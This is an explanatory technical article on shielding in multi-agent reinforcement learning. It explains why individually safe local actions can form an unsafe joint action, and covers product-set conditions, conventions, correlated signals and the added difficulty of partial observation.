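# Shielding in multi-agent systems under partial observation: why locally chosen actions do not settle the joint action

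## Background: shields, joint actions and agents with incomplete views

A shield is a filter on the actions of a learning agent. It allows only actions that a model of the world shows to be safe, so the agent can learn by trial and error without making errors that do lasting damage. Researchers first developed shielding for single agents, where it comes with a strong guarantee. For a group, the guarantee needs further conditions. Suppose two robots start at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, and each needs to reach the far end. Each has a shield that blocks moves into walls and permits moves into empty cells, which would keep the robot safe if it were alone. The robots advance until one empty cell remains between them. Both shields now permit a step forward, and if both robots take it, they collide.

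Each shield is correct according to its own model, but the outcome depends on both moves together, and neither agent in the corridor chooses both. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, trace collisions, deadlocks (here, standoffs in which nobody moves) and livelocks (endless movement without progress) to this same cause. This raises the question of when separate shields, each working from one agent's incomplete view, can keep a whole group safe, and what a designer has to add when they can't.

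### States, actions and observations

A state is a full description of the situation at one time step. In the corridor, listing each robot's cell is enough. A local action is the action one agent picks at that step, such as left, right or stay, and the joint action is the list of all agents' local actions. An observation is the information one agent gets from its sensors, which may be much less than the full state.

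The standard model that ties these together is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team with a common goal whose members act at the same moments on separate, incomplete observations. At every step each agent picks a local action from what it has itself observed. The joint action then changes the state, partly by chance, each agent receives a new observation, and the team receives one shared reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the model as a tuple. With Ωᵢ for the sets of observations, it reads ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, where

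- I is the finite set of agents, n in number;
- S is the finite set of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state;
- Aᵢ is the set of local actions of agent i, and A = A₁ × … × Aₙ is the set of joint actions;
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a takes the system from state s to state s′;
- R(s, a) is the team's reward for joint action a in state s;
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive;
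- O(a, s′, o) is the probability of the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after joint action a has led to s′;
- H is the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards (most uses need only one of the two).

A local policy maps an agent's own history of actions and observations to its next local action. History matters because a single observation may fit many states, and Amato warns that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

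The transition function T takes the joint action as its argument. If one robot is in cell 2 of the corridor and the other is in cell 4, and the first steps right, the next state depends on what the second does. If the second steps left, they collide in cell 3. If it stays, the robots end in cells 3 and 4, and if it steps right, they end in cells 3 and 5. The first robot's action therefore leaves three possible successor states, even though transitions are deterministic. With n agents and m local actions each, fixing one agent's action leaves mⁿ⁻¹ possible joint actions, or 125 for four agents with five actions each.

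Separate views also make planning in the model hard. A single agent that sees the whole state can find an optimal plan in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the finite-horizon problem for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. For four agents with four actions and five observations each, and histories ten steps long, Amato counts roughly 10 to the power of 23.5 million combinations of local policies.

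### How a shield for one agent works

Shields come from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed them for circuits too complex to verify in full. A shield is a small component attached to the circuit's output. It corrects the output only when the output would break one of a few critical rules, and then changes as little as possible. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road, where the two lights must never both be green. If the controller outputs green for both, the shield turns at least one of them red. Each green light is acceptable by itself, and the correction works because a single shield sets both lights. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.

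The computation starts from a finite model of the environment, which may leave out everything irrelevant to safety. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and has to learn to save energy. The model omits how energy use depends on the water level, which is unknown. It includes the tank's capacity of 100 litres, an outflow of 0 to 1 litre per second, and an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The model may be coarse, but it must be conservative, meaning that every sequence of events possible in the real tank must also be possible in the model.

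The designer then marks the bad states, here an empty or overflowing tank. The designer can treat rules about sequences the same way, such as a rule that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Adding the last few settings to the state means that violating this rule also leads to a bad state.

Next comes a game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows for it. Probabilities play no part, so a freak gust of wind counts as much as a breeze. The agent wins if play never enters a bad state. To solve the game, an algorithm works backwards from the set B of bad states:

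D₀ = B

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : every action in s has at least one possible successor in Dₖ}

Each round adds the states from which the environment can force play into the set built so far. The sets only grow and the model is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing and the set has reached its fixed point, D. The states outside D form the winning region W, from which the agent can avoid D forever. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates a round with a delivery drone in the wind. In one cell next to a building, the wind can turn either of the drone's two moves into a crash, so the cell belongs in D even though the drone is still intact there. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model's graph.

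The permitted set follows directly:

shield(s) = {a : every possible successor of s under a lies in W}

For the water tank, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres because an open valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time, the tank can gain 6 litres if nothing flows out, which would bring it from 94 litres to its limit. The shield therefore blocks the action several steps before a violation could occur.

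### Filtering before the choice or replacing after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-posed shield gives the agent the permitted set to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice, forwards it if it is in the permitted set, and otherwise substitutes an action from that set. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both kinds.

Pre-posed shields let the learner choose the action, but they need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-posed shields work with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. However, when a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent receives the reward for an action it did not propose. Designers can credit the reward to the executed action or add a penalty for the rejected one. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield picks the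 first safe one.

Current software supports both forms. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a library that computes shields and connects them to Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. They attribute the method's limited use so far mainly to the lack of such tools. In their shields, an action's risk is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as it can. The user sets a threshold, and the shield permits actions whose risk is at or below it. If no action qualifies, the pre-posed version permits the least risky ones.

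Other recent work reduces what the designer must supply or compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps adjusting shields as new data arrive, with a trade-off between safety and exploration. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) build the shield in parts for a single agent with limited sensing. They report safe learning in environments a hundred times larger than other state-of-the-art model-based methods could handle.

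### What the guarantee says

If its assumptions hold, a classical shield guarantees that, whatever the agent learns, the system never enters a bad state during training or afterwards, and at least one action is always permitted. Every state in W has at least one action whose possible successors all lie in W, since the backward calculation would otherwise have removed that state. The shield permits only such actions, so a system that starts in W stays in W.

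A shield's guarantee depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the model includes everything the real system can do, and that the shield receives enough information to follow the model's state. If a drone's camera fails to recognise a crane, for example, the drone may hit it even though the shield blocks every state that the model labels "collision". The second assumption is that a single chooser controls the action. The formula for the permitted set uses the possible successors of s under a, but if a is only one robot's part of a joint action, those successors also depend on what the other robots do.

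A designer can still use the formula by treating the other robots as part of the hostile environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this in a two-drone demonstration, where the model lets the second drone try to hit the first. The guarantee then holds however the second drone behaves. This assumption may restrict the robots only slightly in open space. But in the one-lane corridor, a hostile robot can always drive the other one back to the end wall and ram it, so every state belongs to D and no shield exists.

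Alshiekh and colleagues also proved a guarantee about permissiveness, meaning how many safe actions the shield leaves available. Their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and the events so far, the action would leave a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can combine safety with the greatest possible freedom once the rule tolerates some probability of failure. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, each with one fatal action. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of these states respects the limit. A shield that never interferes with such agents has to permit both fatal actions, and then an agent that takes the fatal action in whichever state it reaches is certain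 to fail.

Nothing here promises that the agent gets anywhere. A robot that stays in its cell for ever satisfies a rule against collisions perfectly.

### One shield for the whole team

The simplest way to restore the assumption of a single chooser is to treat the team as one. A central shield receives the whole state, or as much of it as the safety rule needs, and checks joint actions. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), define it as a finite automaton that, when it runs alongside the environment, prevents every violation of the safety rule and always permits at least one joint action. In the safety game, all agents together form one player, whose actions are the joint actions in A. The backward calculation and the proof stay the same. In a given state, the shield permits the safe joint-action set, which consists of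 the joint actions that keep the system safe now and later.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) works through this with two agents in a row of six cells, the same setup as the corridor. Its model keeps only the distance between the agents. When the agents are side by side, they have nine joint actions, and the rule forbids three: the left agent moves right while the right one stays, the right agent moves left while the left one stays, or both move towards each other. If the agents propose (stay, left), the shield substitutes (stay, stay). It changes as few agents' actions as possible and penalises the agent whose action it replaced.

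If one empty cell separates the robots, the joint action (right, left) moves both into it, so the game excludes that action. Both (right, stay) and (stay, left) remain allowed, since either robot may enter the gap if the other does not. The same corridor had no safe state against a hostile neighbour, but when a single chooser controls both robots, every state without a collision lies in W because (stay, stay) is always available.

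A post-posed central shield must collect every agent's local action before any agent moves. A pre-posed one returns a set of joint actions, and the agents must all pick the same one. Melcer and colleagues point out that existing methods assume instantaneous communication for this purpose. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five moves per agent, there are 25 joint actions for two agents and almost ten million for ten.

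### Path-finding on a grid

Much of the research on multi-agent shields uses grid path-finding as a test case, because the collision rules are simple and the failures are easy to draw. Several agents occupy free cells of a rectangular grid with obstacles, and each has a target cell. At every step, each agent moves left, right, up or down, or stays still. Two agents conflict if they end a step in the same cell, or if they are neighbours and swap cells, because they would have to pass through each other.

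Not every study counts both shared cells and swaps as collisions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues forbid swaps, whereas Yang and Yoshida count only shared cells. This makes a large difference in the corridor, because two robots that may swap cells can pass through each other and reach their destinations. Collision figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define collisions the same way.

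A viewing radius R limits what each agent observes. In Yang and Yoshida's version, an agent observes the cells within distance R and a rough direction to its own target, and with R = 0 it receives no information about its neighbours. With R = 1, two robots in the corridor with one empty cell between them each observe that the cell ahead is free, but neither observes the other robot.

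## Why individually safe actions can form an unsafe joint action

The two robots in the corridor can collide even if each sees the whole corridor, including the other robot and the one empty cell between them. Each can then work out that (right, left) is the only one of the nine joint actions that ends in a collision, but neither can work out which move the other will make. Since both robots observe the full state, missing information about the world cannot be the cause of the collision.

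### The product-set condition

Write Safe(s) for the safe joint-action set in state s, and Uᵢ for the list of actions that agent i's local shield permits there. The argument then goes:

1. All agents choose at the same moment, and none learns another's choice before making its own.
2. Each agent may pick any action on its own list.
3. So every combination of listed actions can occur, and the joint actions that can occur form the set U₁ × … × Uₙ.
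4. The shields keep the team safe in s only if every joint action that can occur belongs to Safe(s).
5. Therefore the shields keep the team safe in s only if U₁ × … × Uₙ ⊆ Safe(s).

The second premise has to cover every action on an agent's list because a shield must work whatever the agent learns. A trained agent usually settles on a few actions, but one that is still exploring may try anything on its list. If a designer is certain that an agent will never take some action, they can remove it from the list without losing anything.

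The condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If the lists are non-empty and satisfy it in every state of the winning region W, then every joint action that can occur in W leads to a state in W, and the proof for a single agent still applies.

A set of the form U₁ × … × Uₙ is a product set. Melcer and colleagues call a shield Cartesian if its safe joint actions form a product set. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) calls a non-empty product set a rectangle. For two agents, joint actions can be shown as cells in a table with a row for each action of agent 1 and a column for each action of agent 2. Giving each agent a list of allowed actions selects some rows and some columns, and allows every cell where they cross. The safe cells may form any shape, but the cells allowed by local lists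 always form a rectangle.

When one empty cell separates the robots in the corridor, eight of the nine joint actions in the table are safe. Unrestricted lists allow all nine, including the collision. The largest safe rectangles contain six joint actions. Removing "right" from the left-hand robot's list gives one such rectangle, but it rules out two harmless joint actions, (right, stay) and (right, right), along with the collision.

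The loss is larger when the robots stand side by side, away from the end walls, under a rule that also forbids swaps. Six joint actions are then safe, but the largest safe rectangle contains only four. It lets the left-hand robot go left or stay and the right-hand robot stay or go right. It leaves out (left, left) and (right, right), where both robots move in the same direction. These moves are safe for the robot behind only because the robot in front moves too, and separate lists of allowed actions can include either move only by excluding more safe joint actions overall.

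At least one safe product set always exists in W, because a single safe joint action is itself a product set, with one action on each agent's list. In what Melcer and colleagues call the trivial solution, the designer fixes one safe joint action in advance for each situation. So when every agent sees the full state, local shields can keep the team in the same winning region as a central shield, but they leave the agents less freedom. Under the trivial solution, the agents have no choice of action and therefore nothing left to learn.

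### Two readings of "my action is safe"

The corridor shields fail because "safe" can mean two things when an agent's shield certifies a local action. We write a₋ᵢ for the actions of all agents other than i.

- On the optimistic reading, aᵢ is safe if (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∈ Safe(s) for at least one a₋ᵢ.
- On the cautious reading, aᵢ is safe if (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∈ Safe(s) for every a₋ᵢ.

Adalat and colleagues give the smallest case in which the optimistic and cautious readings differ. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the safe set is {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}. For example, 1 could mean entering a free cell and 0 waiting. The optimistic reading allows each agent to choose 1, since entering is safe if the other agent waits, and so it admits the unsafe joint action (1,1). The cautious reading forbids 1 for both agents, since the other agent might also enter, and so it leaves only (0,0). The product sets {(0,0), (1,0)}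 and {(0,0), (0,1)} lie between these two results, and both are safe and larger than the cautious set.

| How the lists come about | U₁ | U₂ | Joint actions that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reading | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | all four, including (1,1) |
| Cautious reading | {0} | {0} | (0,0) |
| Agent 1 has priority | {0, 1} | {0} | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Agent 2 has priority | {0} | {0, 1} | (0,0), (0,1) |

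The safety rule doesn't favour either agent, so the two must agree in advance which has priority. If they haven't, each may take its list from the product set that gives itself priority. Both lists then include 1, so the agents can collide even though each product set is safe. If each gives priority to the other instead, both wait. This is safe, but it is a poor result if the team earns most from (1,0), as in Adalat and colleagues' version.

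The cautious reading is sound but stricter than necessary. If even one agent picks an action that is safe for every choice by the others, the joint action is safe whatever the others do. The cautious reading restricts both agents in this way, while the priority rules in the table restrict only one and so allow more actions.

With more agents, the cautious reading can rule out every action. Suppose three agents share the free cell and at most one may enter. Waiting is no longer safe for every choice by the others, because the other two may both enter. Entering is also unsafe if another agent enters. No agent therefore has an action that passes the test, even though the joint action in which all three wait is safe.

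Adalat and colleagues encountered both problems in their experiments. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until the team reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. Either holder might step off its plate at any moment, so under cautious lists the runner has to stay out of the doorways altogether. In a simulated warehouse, an unloaded robot must not stay in the path of a robot that is carrying a requested shelf in the queue. In some states, no action of the blocking robot meets this rule for every action of the carrier, and the blocking robot's list can become empty. In three of the six tasks, no cautious shield exists for the chosen safety rule.

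Under the reading that matches the product-set condition, which lies between the two, an action of agent i has to be safe for every choice *that the other agents' lists permit*. No agent can determine its list alone, because whether an action belongs on agent 1's list depends on agent 2's list, which depends in turn on agent 1's. The lists have to be fixed together, either by an algorithm that extracts product sets from a central shield or through obligations that the agents hold towards one another.

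### The same fault as a careless projection

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same point in terms of states. To build a shield for one agent, a designer typically projects the set of safe global states, φ, onto the variables that agent observes. A local value then counts as safe if at least one safe global state projects onto it.

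In a two-agent example, the state is (x₁, x₂), each coordinate is 0 or 1, and only (1,1) is unsafe. Agent i observes xᵢ. From (0,0), each agent can play z, which leaves its coordinate at 0, or p, which sets it to 1. The projection of the safe set φ onto either axis is {0, 1}, so every local value looks safe and both local shields may allow both actions. If both agents play p, the system reaches (1,1). Even if both agents observed the full state (0,0), each shield would still allow p, because p leads to a safe state if the other agent plays z.

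Brorholt and colleagues fix this with what they call a restricted projection, which keeps a local value only if every global state that projects to it is safe. Equivalently, one can project the unsafe states and discard every local value they project to. In the example, the unsafe state (1,1) projects to the value 1 on each axis, so only 0 remains and the local shields forbid p. They prove that if each local shield enforces its restricted projection, and the combined shield exists, the whole system is safe.

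The restricted projection applies the cautious reading to states and has the same weakness. It agrees with the ordinary projection when φ can be rebuilt exactly from its projection, for instance when a rule concerns only one agent's own variables. When the rule links several agents' variables, the restricted projection discards every combination that depends on that link. Brorholt and colleagues say their theorem is often of no use in practice because the local shields may not exist. They attribute this to a lack of coordination, meaning offline agreement on "who does what" rather than messages at run time.

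### How much freedom the condition costs

Two rules for n agents, each choosing 0 or 1, give a sense of how bad the loss can get.

Under the first rule, at most one agent may choose 1. With n agents, this gives n + 1 safe joint actions, one in which every agent chooses 0 and n in which exactly one agent chooses 1. A product set contains every combination of choices from the agents' local lists. If two lists contained 1, both agents could choose it at once, so in a safe product set at most one list contains 1. All the other lists are {0}, and the product set has at most two members. Ten agents therefore have eleven safe joint actions, but local lists can allow at most two of them. To allow two, the designer must pick one agent that may choose 1, and the other nine must always choose 0.

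Melcer and colleagues mention a harsher rule, that an even number of agents must pick a given action, say 1. If each of n agents chooses between 0 and 1, half of all joint actions satisfy the rule, which is 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, or 512 out of 1,024 for ten agents. Yet every safe product set contains only one joint action, because an agent with both 0 and 1 on its list could switch between them while the others kept their actions, making the count odd. Under the cautious reading, every list is empty, because no action by one agent makes the total even regardless of what the others do.

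How much freedom local shields can leave therefore depends on how large a rectangle the safe cells of the table contain. The share of joint actions that are safe is a poor guide to this. The even-number rule allows half of them but leaves no freedom, while in the corridor, excluding the one unsafe joint action out of nine also rules out only two safe ones.

Individually safe actions often form a safe joint action. When agents are far apart, no move by one affects the safety of another's, so every combination of individually safe actions is safe. Melcer and colleagues computed a collision shield for two agents with five actions each. On average, their central shield permits 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the local shields they derive from it permit 22.07. The loss is small, but averaging over all relative positions understates the effect of the restrictions, which apply where the agents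 are close together and have to get past each other.

### Choosing at random

One might hope that chance could replace agreement. Let two agents want the same free cell, and let each enter with probability p, independently of the other. If neither enters, they try again, and they stop when exactly one has entered or both have collided. In each round, both enter with probability p² and exactly one enters with probability 2p(1 − p). The chance that the episode ends in a collision is therefore

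p² / (p² + 2p(1 − p)) = p / (2 − p).

At p = 1/2, the chance of a collision is 1/3. Smaller values of p reduce it but make the agents wait longer. At p = 0.1, the chance is 1 in 19 and the agents need about five rounds on average. At p = 0.01, it is 1 in 199 and they need about fifty. Even then, a pair of robots that meets a hundred times has about a 40% chance of colliding at least once. The chance is zero only at p = 0, where neither agent ever enters.

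Giving the agents different probabilities of entering, p and q, does not rule out a collision either. The chance of a collision becomes pq / (p + q − pq), which is zero only if one agent never enters. The agents then avoid a collision because one always gives way, not because they randomize.

Independent randomisation cannot give the guarantee of a classical shield. When agents randomise independently, a joint action has positive probability exactly when each of its local actions does, so the possible joint actions still form a product set. If that set lies inside Safe(s), every combination of local actions is safe, whatever the probabilities. If it does not, an unsafe joint action will eventually occur. Random retries are a sensible method where a collision does little harm, as in computer networks, where the sender only has to repeat a message. They may also satisfy a rule that tolerates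 a small risk.

### Conventions

Another objection is that people routinely solve this problem without negotiating. Drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, pass each other by following the same keep-right or keep-left rule. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes this approach for robots. A social law is a constraint that designers set in advance. It rules out some of each agent's plans but lets the agent rely on certain behaviour from the others. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a central arbiter or negotiation.

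The objection is factually correct, but it is consistent with the product-set condition. Suppose two robots meet head-on on a path with two lanes. They pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but if one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up in the same lane. The two safe joint actions share no local action, so this is the even-number rule for two agents. "Keep right" selects one of the two safe product sets. It works because somebody made the joint decision in advance for all robots. A robot that works out its own rule from the road alone has no reason to prefer right to left.

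How much a convention slows agents down depends on how closely it dictates their behaviour. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe a law for robots on an n × n grid that cannot sense one another. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed, snaking route that visits every cell. The robots never collide, but the number of steps each needs to reach its target grows with n², even if the target was next to it at the start. This is the trivial solution applied to traffic, with one permitted action per robot per step. A second law is for robots that can detect others one cell away. It adds a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first, and the robot that reaches a junction first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Robots following this law can plan routes close to the shortest without colliding. The law had to be designed with some care because, according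 to Shoham and Tennenholtz, naive versions of familiar rules, such as giving way to a robot from the right, quickly lead to deadlocks.

Often several laws would work. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, study two criteria for choosing among them, minimality and simplicity. Preferring laws that forbid as little as possible corresponds to preferring large product sets, but size alone does not always determine the choice. In the example with the safe set {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}, the two larger product sets each have two members and are mirror images of each other. Adalat and colleagues break such ties with a fixed ordering of the actions. Any ordering works as long as the designer applies the same one to every agent.

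Agents that share a goal still need a way to coordinate. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier studies teams whose members all share one utility function and discusses how they can coordinate through imposed conventions or learning. For shielded agents, learning a convention is less attractive because the safety guarantee is supposed to hold during training too, and nothing prevents a collision until the agents have learned the convention.

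Conventions also work only if every agent follows them. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that the theory of social laws assumes obedience, and that if different designers build the agents, some may find it irrational to comply. Shields partly address this problem because they can enforce the law whatever an agent has learned, but they do so only for agents that have them. Two fleets with shields from different makers may also collide even if each follows a sound convention of its own.

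### Correlated strategies and shared signals

A fixed convention gives the same agent priority every time. In game theory, the standard way to avoid this is to correlate the agents' choices. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes players who base their actions on random events they observe. These observations are independent in ordinary mixed strategies but may be related in correlated strategies. In the paper's simplest example, two players watch a single toss of a fair coin and play (top, right) on heads and (bottom, left) on tails. No pair of mixed strategies can reproduce this, because if the first player sometimes plays top and the second sometimes plays left, their independent choices will sometimes produce (top, left), which never occurs when they follow the coin.

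Aumann's treatment of the game of chicken comes closest to the shielding problem. Each player can yield or push ahead. If both yield, each receives 6. If only one pushes ahead, that player receives 7 and the other 2. If both push ahead, they receive nothing. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each player independently pushes ahead with probability 1/3, so both push ahead one time in nine, and each earns 4⅔ on average. Aumann's correlated distribution instead assigns probability 1/3 to each of the other three outcomes, and each player earns 5 on average. If 0 means yield and 1 means push ahead, those three outcomes correspond to the safe set {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}, and correlation lets the players use all of them without ever both pushing ahead.

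Each player has to learn very little for this to work. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review a device from Aumann's earlier work that picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 only whether it picked C. In the free-cell example, agent 1 enters on A, agent 2 enters on C, and both wait on B. A waiting agent cannot tell whether the other is entering, but the two cannot collide, because the device never picks A and C together.

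Aumann was mainly concerned with whether self-interested players would follow such a device. He calls a distribution a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from the suggested action when the others follow theirs. A team with a shared reward and a shield on every member has less need of that part of the theory. What carries over is the structure. For each output σ of the device, the lists have to satisfy

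U₁(σ) × … × Uₙ(σ) ⊆ Safe(s),

so the product-set condition still holds at every step, but the product set can change from one step to the next. Under the at-most-one rule, a signal that names the agent with priority needs only n values to bring all n + 1 safe joint actions within reach. The even-number rule is more demanding. Each product set has a single member there, so ten agents need a signal with 512 values to make use of all their safe joint actions.

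A familiar device of this kind is a traffic light. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Correlated Equilibrium*, describe it as a fair randomising device that sends one agent ahead and holds the other back, so that the bad outcomes never happen and neither side always loses. A signal that isn't random can also work, such as a clock, if all the agents read the same time. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider a scheme in which numbered robots take turns to move, but they reject it because robots may block one another and because the time each robot needs grows in proportion to the number of robots. Turns set by a clock also don't depend on which agent needs to move. Agent 2 may get the free cell when only agent 1 wants to go through, and to avoid this the agents would have to share some information about their intentions.

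The guarantee now depends on the signal as well as the model. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes defective traffic lights, where a driver who sees green knows only with some probability that the crossing traffic sees red. Following such a light may still be the driver's best choice, but a shield can't rely on it to guarantee safety. If both sides can see green at once, both can have "go" on their lists of allowed actions, and the unsafe joint action is possible again.

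## What partial observation adds to the problem

When every agent sees the full state, a designer can fix one safe product set per state in advance, and the agents stay safe without communicating. With partial views, an agent may not know which state's set applies. In the corridor example, if the robots see only one cell in each direction, the designer can still give the left-hand robot priority, so that the right-hand robot may not step forward when a single empty cell separates them. But the right-hand robot cannot see past that cell, so its view is the same as if the other robot were ten cells away. To be safe, it must never step forward into an empty cell, so it can only wait or back away until the other robot reaches it.

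### One list for all states that look alike

A local shield can use only its agent's information. Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* defines an agent's protocol as a function from its local state, meaning all the information it has, to its actions. So the agent must act the same way at any two points where it has the same information, and its shield must return the same list of allowed actions at both.

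Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, turn this into a formula. Suppose the designer has fixed a safe product set L₁(s) × … × Lₙ(s) for every state s, and let Rᵢ(o) be the set of states in which agent i may observe o. The local shield's list for o is then the intersection of the agreed lists over those states:

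Uᵢ(o) = ⋂ {Lᵢ(s) : s ∈ Rᵢ(o)}

Intersecting only removes actions, so it cannot make the team unsafe. Whatever the true state s is, each agent's remaining list is a subset of Lᵢ(s), so every joint action that can occur is still in the agreed product set for s. However, an agent's agreed lists for the states it considers possible may have no action in common. Its shield then cannot certify any action, even though each of those states has safe joint actions.

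Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 × 3 grid on which each agent sees only the cells around its own, diagonals included. Suppose that agents must move at every step, and that agent 1 is in the top-left corner and sees nobody. If agent 2 is in the top-right corner, both could enter the middle cell of the top row, so one of them has to give up that move. If agent 2 is in the bottom-left corner, they could collide in the middle cell of the left column. If agent 1 has to yield in both states, its list of allowed actions is {down} in the first and {right} in the second, and these lists have no action in common. If every agent in a corner has to move clockwise instead, agent 1 goes right in both states, while agent 2 goes down from the top-right corner or up from the bottom-left one. Both designs are safe in each state taken separately, so checking one state at a time would not reveal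 the difference.

How much the intersection removes depends on whether look-alike states have the same safe actions. In one of the paper's test environments, agents on a grid see each other up to two steps apart. No pair of moves can cause a collision from farther away, so all the states that an agent confuses permit every action and the intersection removes nothing. The corridor robots, by contrast, can collide from beyond their view, because they see only one cell ahead but can together close a gap of two. In another environment, called Flashlight, agents see only adjacent squares and have to keep moving. Each can switch on a light that reveals the other within five squares for one step, and the light then has to recharge. Look-alike states in this environment have different safe actions. When the designers picked an arbitrary safe product set for each state, at least one list was empty,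 and only a search for compatible lists produced a shield.

That shield was safe but restrictive. On a 6 × 6 grid with random starting positions and a recharge time of five, the agents earned an average of −20.6, compared with 81.6 under a central shield. When the local shields also used the previous observation, the average rose to 56.0. Memory helps because an agent that has just seen the other one knows roughly where it can be a step later, so there are fewer states to intersect over. The "blind" agents of Yang and Yoshida have an observation that never changes, so a shield that uses only the current observation would have to give each agent one list for the whole episode.

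### Act alike or act differently

In a smaller example from Melcer and colleagues, the outcome depends on which agreed lists the designer chooses. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. In one state, "alike", they must choose the same action, and in the other, "different", they must choose opposite actions. Each state has two safe joint actions, but a safe product set can contain only one of them, so the designer has four ways to fix the lists across the two states.

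| Agreed in "alike" | Agreed in "different" | What agent 1 does | What agent 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,1) | always 0 | 0, then 1 if "different" |
| (0,0) | (1,0) | 0, then 1 if "different" | always 0 |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 1, then 0 if "different" | always 1 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | always 1 | 1, then 0 if "different" |

Suppose agent 1 can tell the states apart and agent 2 cannot. The two middle rows then give a safe rule, in which agent 2 always plays its fixed action and agent 1 matches it or not as the state requires.

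The first and last rows fail for the same pair of agents. Both rows require agent 2 to play one action in "alike" and the other in "different". Agent 2 cannot tell these states apart, so its list is the intersection of {0} and {1}, which is empty. A designer who picks a row at random has an even chance of picking one of these two, although a safe shield exists.

If neither agent can tell the states apart, every row fails, because each requires one of the agents to adapt to the state. If agent 1 always plays x and agent 2 always plays y, their joint action is unsafe in "different" when x = y and in "alike" when x ≠ y. Randomising doesn't help, even with a shared coin, since each of the four joint actions is unsafe in one of the two states. If the states are equally likely, the agents fail half the time whatever they do. A central shield with only these observations would do no better, so here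 the team as a whole lacks the information to tell the states apart.

A team can also fail when its members have all the information between them. Let each agent receive a private signal, 0 or 1, and let the rule be that they must act differently if both signals are 1 and alike otherwise. Anyone who saw both signals would know what is required. Write p₀ and p₁ for agent 1's action on each signal, and q₀ and q₁ for agent 2's. The rule demands

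p₀ = q₀, p₀ = q₁, p₁ = q₀ and p₁ ≠ q₁.

The first three equations make all four actions equal, which contradicts the last, so no local rule is safe for all four pairs of signals. The agents can satisfy at most three, for instance by always playing 0. A single agent with both signals could satisfy all four, so this loss is specific to groups.

### Losing track of the shield's own state

A shield may need to keep an internal state. To enforce the three-second rule for the hot-water tank, for example, it has to record how long ago the valve's setting changed. A central shield for several agents updates this state according to the joint action, so an agent that does not see the others' actions may be unable to make the same update.

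In a 2022 example by Melcer and colleagues, several agents each control one valve. An agent cannot see how the others have set their valves, but it sees the flow of water through every valve. An open valve sometimes, by chance, lets no water through for a step. If agent 1 sees no flow at valve 2, that valve may be closed, or open and momentarily dry. Agent 1 observes the same thing in both cases, but the central shield may have moved to a different internal state in each.

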